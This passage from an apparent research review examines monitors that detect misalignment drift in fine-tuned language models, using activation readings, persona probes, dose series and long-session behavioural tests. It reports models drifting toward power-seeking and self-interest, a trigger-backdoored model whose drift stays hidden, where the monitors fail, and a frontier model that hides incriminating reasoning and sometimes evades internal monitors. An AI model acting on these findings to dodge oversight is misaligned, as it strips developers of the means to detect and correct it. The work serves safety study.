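$$\Delta_t^{(k)} = \frac{(\bar h^{(k)} - \bar h^{(0)})\cdot d_t}{\lVert \bar h^{(0)}\rVert}.$$

A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, predicts the rate of misaligned answers from the seven numbers. The monitor raises an alarm when the predicted rate exceeds 6%.

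Nghiem and colleagues calibrated a monitor for each of four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For calibration, they used LoRA fine-tuning on insecure code, bad medical advice, a mostly harmless set with some jailbroken answers, and ordinary mathematics. They then tested the monitors on 468 checkpoints from three other datasets. Of these checkpoints, 217 were dangerous when measured directly.

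| What the monitor reads | Dangerous checkpoints missed (%) | False alarms on safe checkpoints (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Seven traits | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| One persona vector, for evil | 3.7 | 25.5 |
| The main direction of drift within the seven traits | 18.9 | 4.8 |
| Size of the activation change, ignoring direction | 24.0 | 2.0 |
| Training loss | 47.0 | 15.9 |

The persona vector caught nearly every dangerous checkpoint but raised far more false alarms than the seven traits. Part of the seven traits' advantage comes from the random forest. With the linear regression used for the persona vector, they missed 16.6% of dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 21.1%. The choice of traits also matters, since a random forest using seven unrelated concepts, such as humor and formality, missed 36.9%.

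All five of the monitors' false alarms came from runs that later became dangerous. That is encouraging for a developer whose runs are mostly harmless, but only 12 runs stayed safe, so the true rate of false alarms in such runs could still be as high as about 22%.

The monitors gave little advance warning. Across 24 dangerous runs, they raised the alarm before measured misalignment crossed 6% in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and later in four. Their main benefit is that researchers don't have to question the model at every checkpoint.

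Nghiem and colleagues also ran a matched control, fine-tuning the models on dangerous advice about extreme sports and, separately, on harmless answers to the same questions. In Llama, the harmless training moved the activations 72% as far as the dangerous training did, so a monitor that measured only distance could easily have confused the two. The seven-trait monitors missed 6.2% of the dangerous checkpoints in this experiment and raised false alarms on 0.9% of the safe ones.

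The monitors did much worse outside the conditions they were calibrated for. Without recalibration, the random forest missed every dangerous checkpoint of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and recalibrating on that model lowered the miss rate to 16.4%. Monitors calibrated on LoRA missed about 22% under full fine-tuning, where the drift reached its full size within ten steps instead of about 60. They also failed on models that were misaligned from the start, and recalibration did not fix this. A stability-trained model is also a new starting point, so developers will probably need to recalibrate after the training.

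Neutral prompts can also miss changes that appear only with a trigger. In the Qwen model that Su and colleagues trained with a trigger, the projection on the vector for evil stayed near normal until the trigger appeared. Testing such a model on the 115 prompts would probably reveal nothing unusual, but a monitor that checks every reply in use might detect the change.

### Carrying a probe to new data

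Mahadik and Skapars tried to keep probes from picking up the topics or phrasing of their training data by restricting the probes' inputs. For deception, they had Llama 3.2-3B answer as eight deceptive characters (such as a spin doctor), seven honest ones (such as a fact checker), and a default assistant. For sycophancy, they used five characters of each kind and the default. They averaged the activations for each character and found the directions along which these averages differ most.

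The first direction separated harmful from harmless characters for both behaviors. It also gave useful information when used as a classifier, without labeled examples, on five deception datasets and five sycophancy datasets that had not been used to construct it. Mahadik and Skapars then trained probes on only three numbers per response, its projections on the first three directions. For most pairs of datasets, these probes transferred better than probes trained on the full activations. They sometimes did worse on the dataset they were trained on, as one would expect if the full activations contain quirks of that dataset. Building a single set of directions from both deceptive and sycophantic characters also improved many transfers from one behavior to the other.

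The sycophancy datasets split into two clusters, with probes transferring well within each cluster and poorly between them. The persona directions helped most with transfer between clusters. Mahadik and Skapars leave open whether the clusters reflect distinct states in the model or the way they built the directions. The way they built the directions can't fully explain the split, because probes on the full activations, which don't use those directions, show it too.

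The five datasets may differ in what they measure. Three come from one benchmark and concern emotional validation, indirect answers and acceptance of the user's framing, while the other two come from elsewhere. Comforting a user too readily may well involve different representations from agreeing with a false claim. But the test sets contain only 22 to 40 examples each, and the models are small, including the 8-billion-parameter Llama used to repeat the work. For stability training, it makes sense to check a sycophancy monitor separately on flattery, false agreement and retreat under pressure, because a good score on one may not carry over to the others.

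### Null tests and dose series

A monitor should read zero when nothing has changed and rise as the change grows. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) tests a set of behavioral questions against both requirements, and also takes internal readings of the same models using public code from Nghiem and colleagues.

In the null test, each model version answered every question twice, and a language model classified the answers so that the two samples could be compared. One group of questions tests self-interest, and the aligned answer is to decline resources or access that the task does not need. Across 40 versions, the signed difference between the two samples averaged 0.6 percentage points, and the typical size of the difference was about 3 points. The 95% interval excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, as expected by chance.

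A null test also shows how small a change the instrument can detect. Kaplan defines the minimum detectable drift as the change the test would find 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. With 30 self-interest questions, each in six wordings, the minimum was about 3 points for a model that almost always gave the aligned answer and 6.5 to 11 points for the others. Halving it requires four times as many questions.

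For the dose series, Kaplan fine-tuned versions of Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, on 6,000 medical answers each, varying only the share of harmful answers. The version trained entirely on correct answers served as the reference. The table gives the change in aligned self-interest answers, in percentage points, and the internal reading for power-seeking, as a share of its shift in the version trained entirely on harmful answers.

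| Harmful share of training data | Change with reasoning on | Change with reasoning off | Internal reading (% of full shift) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | 20 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | 49 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | 71 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | 94 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | 100 |

A model trained on 75% harmful answers looked the same as the reference with reasoning on. With reasoning off, its rate of aligned answers was 30 points lower, and the internal reading had already moved most of the way. Allowing 256 tokens of reasoning cut the drift at this dose from 21 points to 5. Replacing the reasoning with rows of meaningless dots may also have hidden some of the drift, though that result is less certain.

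Kaplan suggests that the training examples, which contained no reasoning, mainly changed how the model answers when it doesn't reason first. Stability training on examples without reasoning might likewise steady a model's direct answers but do much less for its answers after reasoning, so both modes need testing.

The internal readings were sensitive but not specific. When Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen only on correct advice, its power-seeking reading shifted, but its behavior did not become more self-interested. This shift was roughly double the additional shift from harmful advice. A threshold based on the unmodified model could therefore raise an alarm after harmless training. Changing only the random seed between two training runs changed the readings by up to about 20% of the full shift, while a new sample of test prompts changed them by only 1% to 3%. So error bars that reflect only the choice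 of prompts are far too narrow.

A monitor for stability training could go through the same checks. The developer would train several models on equal amounts of data, with conversations under pressure making up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the data and ordinary conversations the rest. Repeated runs at 0% would supply the null test. If the projection on the sycophancy vector fell steadily as the share of pressure conversations rose, but results on pressure tests improved only at 100%, the monitor would have detected a change at lower shares that the pressure tests missed. Kaplan's preliminary run included questions about whether a model keeps a correct answer under pushback, but with about 25 probes per dimension it could detect only large shifts.

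### Long coding sessions without access to activations

Outside researchers have to infer drift in closed models from the models' answers. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this in *ContextEcho*, using 57 long, real coding sessions donated by 29 people. They copied the conversation at a chosen point, asked the model an unrelated question in the copy, and then discarded the copy so that the question could not affect the rest of the session. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler text of the same length and turn structure.

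A typical question is about the model's favorite programming language. After the filler, one model replied that it had no preferences, but after the coding session it chose Python. A judge scored each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully like the default assistant). The drift gap is the difference between the average scores in the two conditions.

On one session with 9,643 agent steps, 17 of 23 models from ten organizations had a score gap of at least 0.30. Neither the developer nor the use of reasoning predicted the size of the gap. Across the 57 sessions, the drift was present at the first checkpoint and did not grow. It also persisted when the software compacted the conversation into a shorter one, and the average score gap changed by only −0.03 over 169 compactions.

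These results may be compatible with those of Lu and colleagues, whose models stayed near the assistant end while coding. Lu and colleagues measured activations during replies about code, in conversations of at most 15 turns, whereas Ding and colleagues asked personal questions after much longer sessions. A model could remain a typical assistant while coding and still answer a personal question less cautiously afterwards.

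Ding and colleagues say they measure the style of the answers and do not assume that a hidden persona changed. Steering along the one axis they tested did not reproduce the behavioral effect. The models still answered questions about their identity as the assistant typically would, and unrelated coding sessions caused similar shifts, so the models may have become more direct because of the context. The size of the gap depends on the judge. The main judge gave an average of 0.165 across the sessions, but the judges disagreed about the gap's sign, and the consensus of two of them was indistinguishable from zero. The ranking of the models varied less between judges.

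A short reminder that the model is an AI assistant without preferences, followed by an example of the desired output format, restored the usual style in nearly all models. On other formatting tasks, a placebo with the same structure worked equally well, so the reminder seems to act as a general reset. Naming a favorite language is also a much smaller change than giving up a value. Copying a session would be a better test of stability if the question pressured the model to abandon a correct answer or approve an unsafe code change.

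### What developers report

The system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) lists monitoring feature activations and sampling non-assistant personas among Anthropic's follow-up studies of deception by omission. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), Anthropic says it experimented with sparse-autoencoder features and other interpretability methods as practical tools in its alignment assessment. The card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) also covers analyses of the model's internals, according to *Section 4b*, an unofficial summary. These analyses were part of assessments, which is a different task from monitoring a persona throughout a model's use.

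OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes classifiers that read a model's activations while it is in use. OpenAI added them for GPT-5.6 to detect cyber abuse, so they detect harmful use by people rather than changes in the model's character. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reports that the company runs misalignment monitoring on all external use of Astra that involves tools, which takes significant computing power.

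OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that in adversarial tests it can sometimes evade internal monitors when asked to. A monitor that reads activations does not depend on what the model writes about itself, but Nghiem and colleagues have not tested their monitor on models that deliberately hide their behavior.
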